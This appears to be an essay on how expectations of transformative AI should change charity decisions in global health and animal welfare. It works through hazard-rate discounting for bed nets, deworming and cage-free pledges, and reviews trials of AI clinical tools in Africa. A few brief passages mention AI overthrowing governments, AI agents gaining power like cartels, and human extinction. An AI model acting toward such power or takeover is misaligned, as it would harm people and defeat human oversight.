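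The panel's dates are probably too late. Its members answered before the autumn's results in mathematics and before METR's report. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. But Todd assessed forecasts of what AI can do, and a forecaster who underestimates that can still be right that malaria programmes will take years to change.

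### If progress stalls

AI progress shows little sign of stalling. In spring 2026, the panel's median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a person about 3.4 hours. An Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

Progress could still level off before AI can replace most workers. In Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a reader who uses AI at work every day says that nothing like Patel's forecast is happening there. Patel agrees that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. An employee gets better at a job over months, while a model that can't do this may need constant supervision even if it starts out cleverer. Patel expects automated research to fix the problem. If it doesn't, charities would have better software, but almost all the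 reasons for their work would remain.

### If AI is powerful but spreads slowly

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the best-known case for slow change. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool whose effects depend on how people adopt it, and they reject the common picture of it as something like a separate species. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. With electricity, the change was slow. American factory owners began installing electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but most of the gain in productivity came in the 1920s, after they had rebuilt their factories around the motors.

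The view has survived the results of 2026 because it has always been mainly about how quickly people and organisations can adapt to AI, rather than what AI can do in a laboratory. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and say that adapting to it will take dramatic changes in institutions, but they expect people and organisations to limit the pace more than the technology does. They also announced a non-profit that will study these limits. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that people often accept together: that AI will soon automate AI research, that superintelligence will soon follow, and that it will then transform the world very quickly. Kapoor and colleagues can accept a good deal of the first two and still reject the third, which matters most to a health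 charity.

Forecasters expect a lot of disease to remain even if AI progresses rapidly. Tuberculosis, HIV and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects these diseases to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 500,000 if it progresses rapidly. Many panel members attributed the remaining deaths to poverty and weak health systems, and doubted that new treatments would make much difference soon.

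The economist Tom Cunningham writes that he didn't take AGI literally until recently, and now thinks it would transform the economy almost at once. He isn't sure whether people who make more moderate forecasts really disagree or just define AGI differently. In *Taking AGI Literally*, he imagines AI and robots that can do everything a person can and that double in number every year. Suppose the economy's potential output also doubles every year, but actual output closes only about 3.5 per cent of the gap annually, so that half of a fixed gap would remain after 20 years. After five years, potential output would be 32 times its starting level. Closing even a small part of such a large gap would more than double actual output by then, and raise it by over 60 per cent in the following year.

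This is a good argument that slow spread need not mean slow growth. It is less helpful for predicting what happens to a particular programme, because a country either approves a vaccine or doesn't, and growth could come entirely from places that already have robots. Cunningham also assumes robots that can do all physical work, and until those exist, people will still be needed for jobs such as hanging bed nets.

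### If governments or companies hold AI back

During 2026, slowing AI down went from a fringe demand to something company leaders proposed. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, called for a slowdown in September and outlined a law in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The law would require outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. It would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

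On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). OpenAI would measure ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that companies could easily game this measure and that it misses much of what makes a model capable.

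Others want to go further. Lifland and colleagues want all the companies to pause, and then governments to reach an international agreement. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who has just joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, asks companies to stop improving their methods until they can protect them from theft. None of these plans is law, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would be shaping the rules to suit themselves, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

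Amodei's waiting period would make little difference to other causes, because five waits of 60 to 90 days add up to only 10 to 15 months. A ten-year pause would matter far more. An eight-year campaign to get hens out of cages could finish, and biosecurity teams could build stockpiles before attackers had better help from AI. Patients would also wait longer for any medicines AI might have found, which would make existing medicines more important.

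One animal advocate expects much tighter limits on AI, because of what happened to nuclear power. In the advocate's view, nuclear power could have replaced fossil fuels affordably, but a few accidents turned the public against it, even though air pollution from fossil fuels kills millions of people a year. The advocate expects an accident or attack involving AI to kill dozens or hundreds of people, perhaps in a plane crash caused by a pilot relying on it. Western governments would then restrict AI so severely that it would be useful but no more revolutionary than nuclear power is now, and factory farming would continue.

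Forecasters consider a major AI accident plausible. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. That forecast doesn't cover how governments would react. They could refuse permits for the huge data centres that train the strongest models, as they can for reactors, but anyone can copy a model once it is public. Countries also reacted to nuclear accidents in very different ways. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France still gets most of its electricity from nuclear power and China is building more reactors. Cunningham adds that the more AI could produce, the stronger the temptation to get round the rules. The comparison with nuclear power is a good reason to take a restricted future seriously, but it gives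 little reason to expect restrictions everywhere.

### Abundance, loss of influence and extinction

Forecasters don't expect even a successful AGI to end poverty quickly. The median forecast on Metaculus is that 6.5 per cent of people will still be extremely poor five years after AGI. Given forecasts of world population, that is about 570 million people, compared with roughly 800 million now. This is weak evidence because only 35 people had answered the question, though they had thought about AGI in particular. How soon those still in poverty get help depends largely on who owns the wealth.

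Some problems might outlast poverty. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects average life satisfaction to barely change by 2040, even if AI progresses rapidly. If that's right, people who treat depression or help the lonely could still have plenty of work in a very rich world.

People could also lose influence without a sudden takeover, as governments and companies stopped needing their work. The advocate who compared AI with nuclear power repeats a friend's example, in which AI agents take a fifth of the world's electricity and people learn to live with them, as Mexico has with drug cartels. Farming might continue much as before. In this future, a benefit that stays with a person, such as a vaccination, is more secure than one that depends on an official keeping a promise.

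The median forecast on Metaculus is a 1 per cent chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. This may be too low, because forecasters would get no credit for correctly predicting extinction. Christiano gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Such an AI might not try to overthrow the government.

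### A McDonald's pledge in 2050

The researchers who advised Anima International saw no reason to assume, for example, that McDonald's would honour a cage-free pledge once AI had transformed the economy. They recommended counting only the hens the pledge helps before then. A commenter found this too strict and described six possible outcomes for 2050.

In three of the six futures, the pledge no longer matters. There may be no physical humans left, people may eat something completely different, or they may eat similar food but have become too rich or too poor for McDonald's. In the other three, the pledge could still matter. McDonald's may survive a radical change because people are attached to it and want cheap, convenient food. AI may turn out to be about as important as the internet, or AGI may not have arrived. The commenter saw no obvious reason to think the first three futures were more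 likely than the other three.

One of the researchers replied that even the familiar-looking outcomes are stranger than they seem. Some companies already use a 40 per cent rise in egg prices as an excuse to drop their cage-free pledges, and a new management made up of robots would have a stronger excuse. If McDonald's could run without human workers, somebody would probably also have found a more profitable way to produce eggs than cages. That method might be even crueller, and the pledge wouldn't prevent it. The researcher accepted that the pledge would keep its value if AI is like the internet, but pointed out that AGI might fail to arrive because of a nuclear war, which would also be bad for cage-free campaigns.

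Another commenter thought McDonald's might well last, because most people who grew up with it would still be alive, and adults rarely change their tastes much in ten years. But if everyone were much richer, companies might have switched to cage-free eggs without a campaign. The pledge would then still be in force but would no longer help any hens.

The reply is convincing about a McDonald's run by robots. Someone who accepts the reply and thinks the six outcomes are equally likely would give the pledge a one in three chance of still mattering in 2050. A reader mentioned earlier gave 15 per cent to a future without AGI and almost nothing to the other two in which the pledge survives, so for that reader the chance is about 15 per cent. Neither figure is close to zero, and both leave out the hens that the pledge helps before 2050.

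### Acting for the futures where you can make a difference

Some people defend ordinary charity work by arguing that it should be planned for the futures in which it can make a difference. A card player who can win only with an ace reasons the same way, playing as if the next card will be one because any other card loses anyway. If AI soon solves factory farming or kills everyone, a long campaign for hens will make little difference, so the campaigner should plan for futures in which AI progresses slowly. In those futures, AI neither does the campaign's work nor wipes out its results, and campaigners have decades of evidence about what succeeds.

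This is correct but incomplete. Futures in which a project makes no difference add nothing to its expected value, but it is easy to forget that this value still depends on how likely the remaining futures are.

Suppose a long campaign will spare a million hens if AI is slow, but only 100,000 if AI changes everything after three years. A quick campaign will spare 200,000 hens in either case, all within three years. With a 40 per cent chance of slow AI, the long campaign spares 460,000 hens on average and is clearly better. With a 5 per cent chance, it spares 145,000, and the quick one is better. The two are equal at about 11 per cent. Someone who agrees with Erdil should therefore choose the long campaign. Someone who is nearly certain that Kokotajlo is right should choose the quick one, even though the long one would spare five times as many hens if AI is slow.

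The reasoning is also misleading if AI progress is slow because of something that also harms the campaign. If half of the slow futures follow a war that ends the campaign after three years, the long campaign spares 280,000 hens instead of 460,000. AI may also be a powerful tool for advocates, and they would have less of it if progress stalls.

People who reason this way may also give up too soon on the faster futures. Even then, advocates might be able to stop a law that would keep animal farms going for decades after AI had made them pointless. There are also futures in between, where AI is as important as the internet or somewhat more so. Advocates would then have better technology and perhaps a lot of money from people who had invested in AI, and they could still understand the world well enough to plan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, criticises plans that need more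 time than AI may allow, and plans that assume everything will be decided in 2027 and have no fallback if it isn't. He is writing about AI safety, but a cage-free campaign can avoid both mistakes by asking companies for some changes this year as well as a full switch by 2035.

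## How much of a project's value survives if AI may cut it short?

A campaigner who asks egg companies for some changes this year and a full switch by 2035 has to decide how much the 2035 promise is worth. That depends on the hazard rate, the chance per year that AI changes the world enough to end a project's remaining benefits.

Suppose a project helps 100 people a year for three years and the hazard rate is 10 per cent. The first year's help has a 90 per cent chance of arriving. The second year's has an 81 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.9), because the project must survive both years, and the third year's has a 73 per cent chance. On average the project helps 244 people instead of 300, so its retained share, the fraction of its value that it keeps, is 81 per cent.

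In general, with a hazard rate *h*, a benefit due in year *t* survives with probability (1 − *h*)^*t*. The retained share is the average of these probabilities over the years in which the benefit is due. For a benefit that stays level from year *a* to year *b*, the probabilities add up to

(1 − *h*)/*h* × [(1 − *h*)^(*a* − 1) − (1 − *h*)^*b*]

and dividing by the number of years gives the retained share. At 10 per cent, the first factor is 9. A level thirty-year benefit therefore delivers 9 × (1 − 0.9^30), or about 8.6 years' worth, which is 29 per cent of 30. A benefit that runs from year 11 to year 50 delivers 9 × (0.9^10 − 0.9^50), or about 3.1 years' worth out of 40, which is 8 per cent.

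These figures assume that AI will eventually transform the world. If there is a 25 per cent chance that it never does, the expected share of the thirty-year benefit that survives rises from 29 to 47 per cent (0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 29), because all of it survives in that case.

| Level benefit | 10% a year | 3% a year | 10% a year, with a 25% chance of no transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 3 | 81% | 94% | 86% |
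| Years 1 to 30 | 29% | 65% | 47% |
| Years 11 to 50 | 8% | 42% | 31% |

### Choosing a hazard rate

If the chance of transformation is 10 per cent a year, there is an even chance that it will happen within about six and a half years. At 3 per cent a year, the period is about 23 years. Both rates are close to views that well-informed forecasters now hold.

The annual risk to a particular project can be lower than the annual chance that somebody builds transformative AI, because the AI's effects take time to spread. If those effects need five years to reach the villages where a charity works, the first five years of a thirty-year benefit are safe. With a 10 per cent annual chance, this delay raises the expected share of the benefit that survives from 29 to 45 per cent.

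Someone who thinks rates of 3 and 10 per cent are equally likely should work out the retained share at each rate and average the results. For a benefit that runs from year 11 to year 50, that gives 25 per cent. Averaging the rates first gives a single rate of 6.5 per cent and a retained share of only 17 per cent, which is too low. Most of the distant benefit that survives comes from the case where the rate is low, and using the average rate leaves much of it out. *GiveWell misuses discount rates* makes a similar criticism of GiveWell's use of a single rate.

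A constant rate also makes next year as risky as any later one. Someone who is nearly sure that nothing drastic will happen before 2030 but expects a transformation by 2035 can instead estimate a chance of survival for each year and average those chances.

### Bed nets

GiveWell (2026) breaks down the benefits of a bed-net campaign in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Preventing the deaths of children under five accounts for 63 per cent, and preventing the deaths of older people for 17 per cent. The other 21 per cent comes from higher incomes, because children who avoid malaria may earn more as adults. (Rounding takes the total to 101.)

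The nets give about a year and a half of protection. At a 10 per cent hazard rate, the first year of protection keeps 90 per cent of its value and the following half-year keeps 81 per cent, for an average of 87 per cent. The income gains keep only about 5 per cent of their value if the children start earning 15 years from now and work for 40 years. The campaign as a whole keeps about 70 per cent.

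But a donor's money may not buy protection straight away. In May 2026 GiveWell made its largest grant so far, $276 million for nets that people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo will receive between 2027 and 2029 (GiveWell, *Against Malaria Foundation*, 2026). A two-year wait multiplies the retained share by 0.81, reducing it from 70 to 57 per cent.

The split also varies from place to place. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* put income at 18 to 39 per cent of the benefits for an earlier set of campaigns in four countries. Under the same timing assumptions, nets would keep about 72 per cent of their value at the lower end of that range and 55 per cent at the upper end. GiveWell has since made its estimates more consistent, and income now makes up 20 to 30 per cent of the benefits across its top charities, according to its *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities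 Red Teaming*.

The income gains from nets were doubtful even without AI. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) estimates them from two studies of old malaria eradication campaigns, and cuts the studies' combined estimate by 70 per cent because the evidence is weak. So AI mostly weakens the part of the case for nets that donors already had the least reason to rely on.

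### Deworming

Deworming's value depends far more on income earned many years later. According to Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay*, GiveWell modelled the income gains as starting eight years after a child takes the pills and then staying level for 40 years. Such gains keep 10 per cent of their value at a hazard rate of 10 per cent, and 45 per cent at a rate of 3 per cent.

The institute thinks the gains fade by about 12 per cent a year, which would reduce their total by 60 per cent. GiveWell relies mainly on a Kenyan trial that measured incomes about 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment, and it is unsure whether the three surveys show a real decline or noisy measurements of a steady effect. This disagreement matters a lot if the world stays normal but hardly at all if the hazard rate is 10 per cent. At that rate, steady gains would keep 10 per cent of their value. Fading gains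 would keep 22 per cent because they come earlier on average, but their total is 60 per cent smaller to begin with, so what survives would be 9 per cent of the total for steady gains.

GiveWell discounts future income by 4 per cent a year. Of this, 1.4 percentage points allow for events that would stop the benefits from arriving, such as a catastrophe, political instability or a major change in the economy. At that rate, the chance of any such event would reach 50 per cent after about 49 years. One critic used a 2022 forecast of a 50 per cent chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2040, which implies a chance of about 3.8 per cent a year from AI alone. The critic suggested raising the overall discount rate to 7 per cent, which would cut the estimated value of deworming by about 45 per cent.

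Even a small change matters. Joshi (2022), in *SoGive review of GiveWell’s discount rates*, found that moving from 4 to 5 per cent reduced deworming from 13.5 times as cost-effective as giving people cash to 11 times. Adding a 10 per cent hazard rate on top of the existing 4 per cent would leave about 14 per cent of the value, or 1.9 times cash. (The figure is 14 per cent and not 10 because the 4 per cent discount already gives the latest years less weight.)

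Kokotajlo, who expects transformative AI soon, asked GiveWell about discounting the future more steeply. GiveWell replied that its discount rate applies only to future earnings, and that it didn't expect a rate of 10 per cent to change its list of top charities, though deworming would look worse. That is plausible, since its top charities get most of their value from preventing deaths. But because GiveWell doesn't apply the rate to those deaths, its answer doesn't address how AI might affect the rest of a saved child's life.

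### Cage-free pledges

The researchers who advised Anima International applied a discount of this kind to the charity's pledges from food companies in Poland. They started from an estimate by Šimčikas in *Cost-effectiveness of Anima International Poland*, which allowed for the chance that pledges stop mattering because of extinction, the collapse of society, cultivated meat or animals bred not to suffer. Šimčikas put this chance at 1.5 per cent a year until 2049, 2.5 per cent a year until 2150 and 1 per cent a year after that. After 25 years at the first rate, 69 per cent of pledges would still matter. After about 12 more years at the second rate, half would, so the median life of a pledge is 37 years.

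The researchers thought this took too little account of AI and drew a steeper curve with a median of nine years. They described their approach as a simple model of 10 per cent a year, but a constant 10 per cent would give a median of under seven years. A median of nine years needs an average of about 7.4 per cent a year, so their curve must start more gently. They called the approach oversimplified and didn't strongly endorse it.

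Cutting the median by three-quarters reduces the value of a pledge by less than that. A pledge helps hens only for as long as they would otherwise have been in cages, and the animal advocates Šimčikas consulted expected an EU cage ban to take effect around 2055. The pledge would therefore have made little difference during much of the 37-year median. If we treat a pledge as a constant benefit lasting thirty years, it delivers about 24 years' worth of help on the original schedule and 11 years' worth at 7.4 per cent, a loss of a little over half.

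Those figures are for a pledge that is already due. A typical Polish pledge was made about seven years before its deadline. At 7.4 per cent a year, a new pledge with that much notice would keep only 22 per cent of its value, compared with 38 per cent for one already due. Advocates who expect AI soon therefore have a reason to spend more time making companies keep old pledges and less on winning new ones.

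The researchers also offered a simpler rule, which they called viable but very simplistic, of ignoring everything that happens after ten years. For a benefit that starts at once and lasts indefinitely, the rule is fairly close to a 10 per cent hazard rate, since it counts ten years of benefit and the formula counts nine. It does badly for a benefit that lasts exactly ten years, which it counts in full although the formula counts 59 per cent. It also gives no value to a law that takes effect in year 11 and lasts until year 50, although at a 3 per cent hazard rate that law would deliver nearly 17 years' worth of benefit.

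One commenter who expects AI to automate remote work in about 20 years preferred a discount of 3 per cent. They also tested the ten-year rule on the Shrimp Welfare Project, assuming that a stunner starts working about 19 months after a donation and then helps for ten years. Counting only the first ten years after the donation leaves 84 per cent of the benefit, and counting only the first five leaves 34 per cent. A hazard rate of 10 per cent a year leaves about 52 per cent. The cut-off therefore matters a great deal even for a fairly quick project, and using a yearly rate avoids having to choose one.

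### Survival, income and lock-in

All these calculations assume that a transformation simply wipes out whatever benefits remain. But the effect depends on what kind of transformation it is.

If AI ends poverty, later income gains lose much of their value. An extra $40 a year matters far less to someone who has $50,000 than to someone who has $2,000. But GiveWell measures gains in doublings of consumption, so it counts a 2 per cent rise as worth the same to both. Deworming could therefore keep some value in a rich world if healthier people still earned more. If machines did nearly all the work, better health would no longer raise anyone's pay.

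A net that saves a child this year lets that child live to see the better world. AI could make the net unnecessary only if it dealt with malaria in that village during the year and a half that the net works. So if AI goes well, the 87 per cent figure is too low for the deaths that nets prevent.

GiveWell values preventing a young child's death as much as doubling one person's consumption for 116 years, regardless of how long the child goes on to live. If it counted years of life instead, the value would fall as the risk of extinction rose. Suppose the child would normally live another 60 years, and AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone ten years from now. The child can then expect 55 more years (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 10), so saving them keeps 92 per cent of its value. With a 50 per cent chance of extinction, it keeps 58 per cent.

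If there is also a 30 per cent chance that AI brings medicine that doubles the child's remaining life to 120 years, and the chance of extinction stays at 10 per cent, the expected figure becomes 73 years (0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 120 + 0.6 × 60). AI would then have made saving the child more valuable. This conclusion depends heavily on the 30 per cent, which is a guess, and anyone can make the result as large as they like by assuming lives of thousands of years. The same reasoning favours AI safety work, since avoiding extinction would give everyone now alive a chance of a longer life.

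This argument would be weaker if nets only delayed children's deaths by a few years. Fink et al. (2022) studied how net use in early childhood was related to later survival in Tanzania. According to 2 Minute Medicine (2022), children who slept under treated nets had a 40 per cent lower risk of death. There was no sign that more of them died between the age of five and adulthood, though the range of uncertainty was wide. Families chose whether to use nets, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. In *Are our Top Charities saving the same lives each year?*, GiveWell also expects longer-term survival benefits, but says it has thought less about what happens after the age of five.

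Hens don't benefit in the same way. A laying hen usually lives less than two years, so a hen that gets out of a cage in 2027 will be dead before most forecasters expect AI to improve her life.

If AI entrenches a problem, early progress on it may become more valuable. Suppose a campaign changes a law so that 20,000 fewer hens a year live in cages, and ten years later AI helps to keep that law in place for another century. The campaign helps 200,000 hens in the first ten years and two million afterwards. Even a 5 per cent chance that AI prolongs the law in this way adds 100,000 hens in expectation, half the number helped in the first ten years.

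But if the law would have changed anyway before it became permanent, the campaign deserves no credit for the century. AI might also make a bad version of the law permanent. The researchers who advised Anima International reject arguments that rest only on the huge number of animals the future might contain, because a campaign today could as easily harm those animals as help them. They would count such effects only where someone can give a specific reason to expect them. A clause that a government is about to write into a treaty might qualify, but a general hope that kinder laws will last would not.

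### When should the discount change a decision?

Undercutting changes the choice between two projects only if the alternative is worth less than the first project's full value but more than its retained value. If the alternative is worth more than the full value, it was already the better choice, and if it is worth less than the retained value, the first project is still better.

If AI poses no hazard, deworming is worth 13.5 times as much as giving people cash, compared with 8 times for a net campaign at the lowest figure GiveWell accepted for its top charities in late 2024. A 10 per cent hazard rate reduces deworming to 1.9 times cash and nets to about 5.6, so a donor choosing between them should switch to nets. A donor whose only alternative is giving people cash should still fund deworming.

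The alternative needs to be discounted too, which is easy to forget. A safety researcher may need five years to develop a technique that is useful only if it is ready before transformative AI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 10 per cent a year, the chance of finishing in time is 59 per cent (0.9^5), and it is lower for someone new to the field who first needs years of training. If the research would be worth 120 with certain success and a bed-net programme is worth 100 before discounting, their discounted values are about 71 and 70.

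Other uncertainties can be much larger than the one about AI. Šimčikas compared Anima's future work on cages with its work on chickens farmed for meat, using two ways of weighing mild pain against severe pain. Under one, the cage work was more than twice as valuable per dollar, while under the other, the meat chicken work was about twelve times as valuable. An advocate choosing between them would learn more by thinking about how to weigh pain than by refining a forecast of AI.

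### Giving sooner

A donor who can invest money and give it later faces a similar calculation. If investments grow by 5 per cent a year after inflation, waiting a year turns $100 into $105. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that the need has gone by then, or that nobody is left to help, the $105 is worth only $94.50 in expectation. If the chance is 3 per cent, it is worth $101.85, so waiting is slightly better. This assumes that a dollar does as much good next year as it does now.

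Large funders have started to reason this way. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, raised its 2026 funding for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives two reasons. The main one is that the funder expects far more money for global health in the coming years, so the best opportunities are cheaper to fund now than they will be once other donors arrive. The secondary reason is that if transformative AI goes safely, it could make the world so much richer that people need less help later, which favours spending a fixed sum faster. Because AI was only a secondary reason, the decision is only modest evidence that big donors are acting on short timelines.

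One biologist who works on lung disease and has pledged to donate some of their income argued for giving now whether superintelligence goes badly or well. If it goes badly, the biologist won't be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes well, nobody will need the help much. A reply described a third possibility, in which most people lose their jobs to AI and wealth depends on what people owned beforehand. Billions might then need help, and a donor who had saved would have much more to give. This is a good reason for some donors to save part of their money, especially if they own shares that would rise in that future. It's a weaker reason to withhold money from malaria charities, because a later gift can't help children who die in the meantime.

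Spending faster can also mean funding less effective projects. As part of speeding up its spending, Coefficient Giving halved the good it requires each dollar to do in its work on health and wellbeing. At a 10 per cent hazard rate, halving what a dollar achieves loses as much value as waiting between six and seven years. A funder that expects AI in the 2030s should therefore fill good funding gaps quickly, but it should not fund projects half as good just to avoid a delay of a year or two.

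Giving sooner helps only if the charity also spends sooner. *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history* tells donors that GiveWell will still spend their money very effectively, but may take longer. At a hazard rate of 10 per cent a year, money loses 19 per cent of its expected value over two years, whether it sits in the charity's account or the donor's, so a donor in a hurry has reason to ask when the charity will spend it.

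## What do AI-related versions of these careers look like, and do they work?

People in global health and animal advocacy can also respond to AI by bringing it into their work. Some use it to work on current problems, such as wrong diagnoses in a Nairobi clinic. Others try to influence AI systems, or the rules and institutions around them, in ways they hope will last through the AI transition. People in biosecurity already do both, for example by using AI to spot outbreaks and testing whether new models would help an attacker.

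Researchers have tested several AI tools for clinics, because such tools can show results within weeks. Nobody can yet measure whether changing an AI model's values in 2026 will help hens in 2040, and the evidence on that kind of work covers only the early steps.

### An AI safety net in Nairobi

Penda Health runs a network of private clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer instead of a doctor. Clinical officers train for three years and then spend a year as interns. Since January 2025, a tool called AI Consult has used an OpenAI model to check each patient's record while the officer fills it in. A green mark means the model flagged nothing, and a yellow one offers advice that the officer can ignore. A red one opens a warning that the officer has to acknowledge before going on. Officers had to click a button to get advice from an earlier version, and they used it in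 only about 60 per cent of visits.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to officers with and without AI Consult. Independent doctors looked for mistakes in the records. Officers with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors, which means it prevented about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits. These officers also seemed to learn from it. The share of their visits that initially triggered a red warning fell from 45 per cent at the start of the study to 35 per cent by the end.

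The patients did not clearly do better. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients whose officer had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All but one of the study's authors worked for Penda or OpenAI. The doctors also judged the care from written records, so a tool that prompts officers to write fuller notes could make the care look better than it was.

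Penda had already improved a lot without AI. In 2019 and 2020 it added simple automatic reminders to its records system and worked on quality in other ways. Within a year, officers' adherence to national guidelines rose from about 40 per cent to over 90 per cent. The reminders covered only some common conditions, and AI Consult caught mistakes they missed. But a clinic with neither should probably start with the reminders.

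### A randomised trial of the same tool

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested AI Consult more rigorously. They gave it to 52 of Penda's clinical officers, chosen at random from 103, and followed 9,691 patients for two weeks. They counted a treatment as a failure if the patient came back with the same problem, needed emergency or more specialised care, or was harmed, for example by a missed diagnosis. The doctors who judged the failures didn't know which officers had the AI.

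Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of the patients whose officer had the AI and 2.0 per cent of the others. However, some clinics had many more patients in one group than in the other. After allowing for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the AI prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a range of uncertainty from 13 fewer failures to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but there could be a modest benefit or none, because the trial was only big enough to detect a halving of the failure rate.

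As in the earlier study, the officers' notes improved. Reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the officer had AI. One reason this didn't clearly help patients may be that about 98 per cent of them had no treatment failure anyway. Officers also often ignored good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92 per cent of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed the advice fully in about a fifth of these cases and partly in 57 per cent. The experts thought most of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

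The trial used GPT-4o, now a very old model, and a newer one would give better advice. But AI's medical knowledge was probably not the main obstacle. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* reports that AI models did better than Kenyan clinicians on written cases. In a similar test in Rwanda, AI models beat local clinicians by 0.7 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale. Their scores dropped by only 0.2 to 0.3 points when the cases were in Kinyarwanda.

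Running the model cost about 4 cents per patient, or $40 per 1,000 patients. If it really prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, that is $8 per failure prevented. This leaves out staff training, computers and the cost of building the tool, and most of the failures were much less serious than a death. But patients whose officer had the AI also spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, so even a small health benefit could make the tool worth having. Researchers would probably need more than 100,000 patients to find out whether it prevents deaths or hospital stays.

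Penda already audits its officers' work, so AI might do more good in clinics with worse care. But many such clinics couldn't use AI Consult, because it can check only typed records. According to the newsletter Under Development, only 5 per cent of doctors in a 2024 survey in Bangladesh kept digital patient records.

Much of the human work at Penda went into fitting the AI into consultations. In early tests, the advice came when the officer sent the patient to the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Penda's staff moved the check earlier and then had to reduce the number of red warnings, because officers start to ignore them if there are too many. Someone with experience running clinics is well suited to this work, and a better model doesn't remove the need for it.

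### Heart disease, tuberculosis and skin conditions

In a Nigerian trial of 1,232 pregnant women and new mothers, researchers tested AI that looks for weak hearts using a digital stethoscope and a recording of the heart's electrical activity. According to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, doctors found the problem in 4.1 per cent of the women screened with AI and 2.0 per cent of those who had the usual care, or one extra case for every 47 women screened with AI. *Contextual challenges in implementing artificial intelligence for healthcare in low-resource environments* says that about half of Nigerian women diagnosed with heart failure linked to pregnancy die, often after a late diagnosis. Earlier detection could save many lives, but the trial's main result is about detection, and women who are diagnosed still need drugs and follow-up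 care.

*Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence for Public Health Systems in Africa*, a November 2026 review, found no randomised study in Africa showing that an AI tool had improved patients' health. It recommends comparing AI with cheaper technology that already works, such as text messages, which reach most people who own a phone.

Sceptics also argue that AI trained in one place works badly in another. Under Development gives the example of a tuberculosis model that flagged only about 25 per cent of abnormal chest X-rays in South Africa. The figure appears to come from *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* (Fehr, Konigorski and colleagues, 2021), whose full results are much more encouraging.

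The software gives each X-ray a score from 0 to 100, and health workers test a person's sputum for tuberculosis if the score is above a cut-off they choose. In a pilot with 1,090 people, Fehr and colleagues used a cut-off of 60, based on earlier studies. The software flagged only 54 of the 198 X-rays that a radiologist considered abnormal, or 27 per cent. They then lowered the cut-off to 25. At that level, the software would have flagged 85 per cent of the abnormal X-rays, but also about a third of the normal ones. The survey found 99 people with confirmed tuberculosis, nearly four in five of whom had no symptoms and were tested only because of the software. The next version of the software did about as well as the radiologist.

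Software that detects tuberculosis from chest X-rays is now one of the better uses of AI in poor countries. *Analysis of tuberculosis prevalence surveys in Africa* reports that leading products detect 86 to 91 per cent of cases in African countries with a lot of tuberculosis and can run without an internet connection. But health workers still need to choose the cut-off score for a positive result carefully. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* compared 12 products on South African patients and found that the right cut-off varied widely, even between versions of the same product.

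Sceptics have a stronger case with skin disease. In *Using artificial intelligence on dermatology conditions in Uganda*, Kamulegeya, Bwanika and colleagues (2023) tested an app on 123 photographs of Ugandan patients' skin conditions. The app's five most likely diagnoses included the right one for only 21 photographs, or 17 per cent. The app's company had reported 70 per cent on its own images, of which an estimated 5 to 10 per cent showed dark skin. The app didn't recognise any of the fungal infections, the most common problem in the Ugandan photographs.

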